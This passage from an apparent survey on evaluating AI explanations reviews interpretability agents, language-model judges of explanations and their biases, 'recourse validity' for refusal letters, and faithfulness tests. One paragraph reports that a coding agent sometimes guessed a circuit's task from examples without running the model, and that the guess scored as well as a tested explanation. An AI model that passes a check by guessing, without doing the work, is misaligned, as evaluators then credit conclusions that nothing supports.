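Exact match on role labels is the easiest measure to compute here and the most repeatable, but also the coarsest. One label, "mapper", is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. Qwen's score of 0.67 looks reasonable compared with the other models' scores, but its descriptions were far worse than theirs.

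None of the automatic scores shows whether an agent had good evidence for its explanation. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4's score for the circuit's task fell only from 0.63 to 0.60.

They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the circuit's task 76.7% of the time, the same rate as their own agent using the same language model. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. On a benchmark with reference answers, a correct guess scores as well as a tested explanation. An ordinary model has no reference answers, so the experiments are the main reason to believe the explanation.

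The researchers also tested their agents on one circuit of that kind, a set of ten components that the language model Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. This took far more human work, because they had to establish each component's role through their own experiments and have three people rate the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a high automatic score on small, program-like circuits may not carry over to a model that nobody designed.

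## Language models as graders of explanations

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study of circuits compared each description with a reference answer. Most explanations have no reference answer, but an LLM judge can still score them because it needs only criteria written in words. This makes LLM judges easier to adapt to new kinds of explanation than any other automatic method. A developer could use one judge for both a caption on a radiologist's heatmap and a letter to a refused loan applicant by rewriting the prompt rather than inventing a new formula for each.

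*Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) makes an especially ambitious case for this approach. It argues that once a system can explain its outputs, evaluators can assess it through those explanations, whatever the task or domain. It proposes using the quality of the explanations to measure how well the whole system performs.

### How a judge produces a score

The prompt usually contains the case, the explanation, a definition of each criterion, a scale and a format for the reply. For example, the model might have to rate how clearly the explanation is presented, from 1 to 7, and justify the rating in one sentence.

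Language models used as judges have known biases. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) warns that they may favour long answers and apply criteria inconsistently. The wording of the prompt and the order of the explanations can also affect their verdicts. Researchers try to limit these effects by defining each criterion precisely, randomising the order of explanations and comparing some of the scores with human ratings.

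Telling a judge to adopt a reader's point of view can introduce another error. Groth and colleagues generated a deliberately unsound but persuasive case for an experimental dementia drug. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated its soundness 1 out of 5 by default, but 3 when told to judge as a lay reader. GPT-4o-mini's ratings didn't change with the instruction. The higher rating is an error because soundness doesn't depend on the reader, as clarity reasonably can. This was a small demonstration with old models, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

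### XAI-Arena

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual method called DiCE, and two methods that describe a model's overall behaviour. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness, in four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user.

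As a check on the judge's ratings, 48 people recruited online also rated explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. The main comparison used four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Each was rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings, with one rating in each pair from people and the other from the judge. The correlation was 0.69, and the paired ratings differed by 0.87 points on average.

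This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 32 pairs differ both in which explanation was rated and in which quality it was rated on. Across the whole experiment, the judge's ratings averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also tend to rate clarity higher than actionability, the correlation could be high even if the judge couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

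The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four explanations. They ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed the human order, possibly because it generally rated counterfactuals as the most actionable. One counterfactual in the study's appendix raises a customer's total charges from 221 to about 8,285, which few people would know how to act on.

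Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 answered the same 9,988 text-only prompts, each pairing an explanation with one of the four roles. When they rated how understandable an explanation was overall, the correlation was 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude but −0.02 between Claude and Mistral.

The experiment also does not show that the judge can stand in for particular readers. The main comparison averaged the judge's ratings across its four roles, so it did not test whether GPT-5.4 playing a manager rates explanations as managers do. The judge did give lower ratings for simplicity as an end user than as a developer, by 1.84 points on average, which seems sensible. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the judge for large-scale screening and human studies to confirm its results.

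### Explanations of software failures

Porbeck and colleagues studied explanations of why a program failed a test. Twelve people with a background in software engineering, mostly graduate students, judged 24 explanations of eight bugs. They decided whether each explanation identified the problem, gave a clear chain of causes, suggested usable next steps and was brief enough. Three language models answered the same yes-or-no questions.

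The table shows how often the models' answers matched those of individual participants. The last column gives the agreement a judge would have reached by always answering yes, which equals the share of participants' answers that were yes.

| Criterion | Average of the three judges | Always answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Gives a clear chain of causes | 74% | 78% |
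| Suggests usable next steps | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria. But the judges did no better than a program that approved everything. The published figures imply that each of the 24 explanations had the approval of at least half of the participants on each of those criteria. The sample therefore contained no explanation that most people rejected on any of the three, so it could not show whether judges would reject a bad one.

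Participants disagreed more about brevity, so even a judge that always gave the majority answer would have matched only 67% of their answers. The language models rated about 90% of the explanations brief enough, compared with 58% for people.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the scores are useful, because it compares them with successful repairs rather than with opinions. The researchers gave language models the explanations, asked them to repair the bugs, and reran the failed test. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs passed when the explanation's total score was in the top quarter, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter and 50% with no explanation. The total also included two simple computed checks, for reading level and references to the code. Some of the gap may exist because easy bugs are easier both to explain and to repair.

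*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* suggests that a judge can behave consistently across subjects.

That 2026 paper compared a judge with human raters on 192 explanations of image classifications. On a measure that tolerates small differences, agreement varied little, from 0.77 for textures and everyday objects to 0.81 for flowers. Agreement on conciseness was 0.92, so the trouble with brevity in the software study may not apply elsewhere.

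### Explanations from compressed models

Wang and colleagues used judges to make a finer distinction, between explanations from the original and compressed versions of Qwen2.5. None of the correlations between judges and people was statistically significant.

The three judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B. For written reasons, DeepSeek-R1's average trustworthiness ratings were above 4.7 out of 5 for 11 of the 12 model versions, which left little room to tell those versions apart. People's average ratings ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. For counterfactuals, people gave the uncompressed 72-billion-parameter model the highest trustworthiness rating of the 12 versions, while DeepSeek-R1 gave it the second lowest.

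With only 12 versions to compare, a correlation had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and the best one for written reasons was 0.51. The study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. It also shows that agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the trustworthiness of written reasons had a correlation of 0.86, yet neither model's ratings reliably tracked people's. Wang and colleagues suspect that when explanations differ only slightly, judges rely on surface features such as fluency and length. Namazov and colleagues also warned against accepting judges' verdicts on legal extracts uncritically.

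### Explanations of refused requests

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how to use a language model as a judge. It studies explanations of refusals made under fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation mentions only that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because it still owns the home.

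Arunkumar calls the missing quality "recourse validity". If *D* is the decision rule and *x* is the set of facts in the request, an explanation is recourse-valid if there is some *y* such that

*D*(*y*) = allow, where *y* differs from *x* only in facts that the explanation cites

Facts that define the request stay fixed, because applying for a different grant does not overturn the original refusal. When several reasons each justify a refusal, a valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. A program can check this exactly because the rules are known.

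The experiment used seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more reasons, citing only one correct reason almost never gave valid recourse. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations. For refusals with several reasons, the strongest commercial models gave valid recourse in 92–99% of cases, while the smaller open models did so in 23–70%.

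Three judges then rated 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for each rating, which is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation with valid recourse gets a higher rating than one without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly.

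| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: true reasons | AUROC: would the change work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges approved most explanations, and their ratings barely separated useful advice from useless advice. This was largely because of the question, since an explanation can give a true reason for a refusal and still not help the person get a different decision. A program that checked whether the explanation named a real reason had the same problem. For the smaller open models, its AUROC was 0.93 when a refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several.

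The judges regained much of their usefulness when asked about the outcome. GPT-6 Luna's average ratings on that question also ranked the 20 models in almost the same order as the exact check, with a correlation of 0.99.

The judges' high figures for overall quality may be partly due to the order of the questions, because they answered that one immediately after the question about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same 700 explanations, while its AUROC for the outcome hardly changed. A strong judge could therefore detect much of the problem from a general question about quality, but it did better when the prompt specified what mattered.

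Even when asked the right question, Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, and Arunkumar could tell it apart from the better judges only because the exact check existed. An organisation that has not turned its rules into code would have more use for a judge, but would find it harder to tell whether it had chosen a good one.

Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it never suggests. When three of the open models had to say exactly what to change, advice from recourse-valid explanations worked as written in only 59–64% of cases. An explanation can also pass by citing every changeable fact, so recourse validity, like many of the earlier metrics, needs a companion metric. Arunkumar reports the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason.

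### How practitioners use and doubt the scores

The nine people interviewed for *ExCritique* were five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students. Three had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as evaluating translations. The interviewees used automatic scores mainly to save time. One checked a sample of examples by hand but found this unsatisfactory. One professor's team collects human ratings for a small part of the data and compares them with the automatic scores.

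Participants wanted to know how a system had arrived at a score. One said they trust a score if it matches their own judgement. This is a reasonable spot check, but it favours plausibility, because a grader that shares a person's mistaken expectations will also seem trustworthy.

The tool shows the evidence behind three automatic scores for explanations of answers about images. In one example, a model described the relationship between a cow and some sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was that they were competing. Despite the wrong answer, the explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for covering the relevant concepts because it mentioned both animals. It scored only 0.33 for claims supported by the image, partly because a photograph can't confirm general knowledge about how animals interact, so the low score doesn't only reflect errors in the explanation.

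In a test, 16 people flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems in ten minutes with the tool, compared with 1.69 with a simpler display. Nobody independently checked whether these were real problems. The result suggests that showing the evidence helps people question scores, but the process still requires a person.

### What the text alone cannot show

Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant and send her the same letter, which gives her low balance as the reason. The first bank's model did rely on her balance, but the second bank's model relied on her mistyped email address, so only the first letter gives the true reason. A language model that sees only the application, the decision and the letter has identical information in both cases, so it has no basis for scoring the letters differently. A more capable grader would have the same problem, because its prompt would still not include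 what each bank's model relied on.

A language model judge can assess whether an explanation is plausible. It may also guess at faithfulness from general knowledge, which seems to have happened in XAI-Arena. The judge was given the names of the explanation method and the type of model being explained, and it rated how closely the explanation reflected that model's real reasoning. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings, with SHAP rated highest and LIME lowest. This is consistent with the judge largely rating the methods' reputations, although the explanations also differed in form.

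Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these faithfulness ratings with metrics that run the model. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a metric that removes the top-ranked features. Their correlations with three stability metrics were higher, at 0.66 to 0.75, but stability is a different property from faithfulness. SHAP was also generally more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Adding a plot to the text raised the average faithfulness rating, although a plot does not change how the model made its prediction.

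Language models can answer some questions that researchers call "faithfulness" from the text alone. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether judges notice illogical or missing steps in written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a judge to decide whether the reasoning mentioned that a hint had influenced the answer, and the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. Neither task requires the judge to know whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

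### Giving the judge more information

One reply is that developers can give the judge the information that the text lacks. *SimXAI* (2026) studies systems that explain predictions in conversation. Its judge could compare each response with the output of an explanation tool, and it agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether the response was faithful to that output. Agreement on whether a question depended on earlier conversation was also about 90% for a system that classifies sentiment, but 76.6% for one that predicts heart rate. The faithfulness result is useful, but this check is limited by the quality of the tool. If the tool is SHAP, a response that reports its numbers perfectly still has all of SHAP's limitations.

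Records of behaviour are better evidence when the explanation is about what a system did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) gave a judge a structured report of an agent's actions and found that the judge's scores partly captured whether an explanation matched the original record. The study also reports "negative recall", the share of explanations people rejected that the judge also rejected. A judge that approved everything would score zero, so this measure would reveal the leniency that simple agreement did not show in the software study.

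A more detailed rubric, written by a person or a model, might also help. The refused-request experiment shows how much a better question can improve the judging. But a rubric changes what the judge looks for without giving it any more information, so it could not help the judge tell the two banks' letters apart.

A grader with access to the explained model can test whether an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation, constructs new situations and predicts what the explained model will do in each. A program then runs the explained model to check the predictions. On "why" questions, one existing system scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.08 for faithfulness. A judge that rewarded fluency would have approved of these explanations, even though they were almost useless for predicting the model.

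In this design, the language model proposes the tests but does not decide the result. It can still make mistakes, such as constructing an impossible situation or relying on its own expectations instead of the explanation. Different explanations also lead to different tests, which may not be equally hard. The method also requires permission to run the model being explained on new inputs, which a bank's developers have but a refused applicant usually does not.
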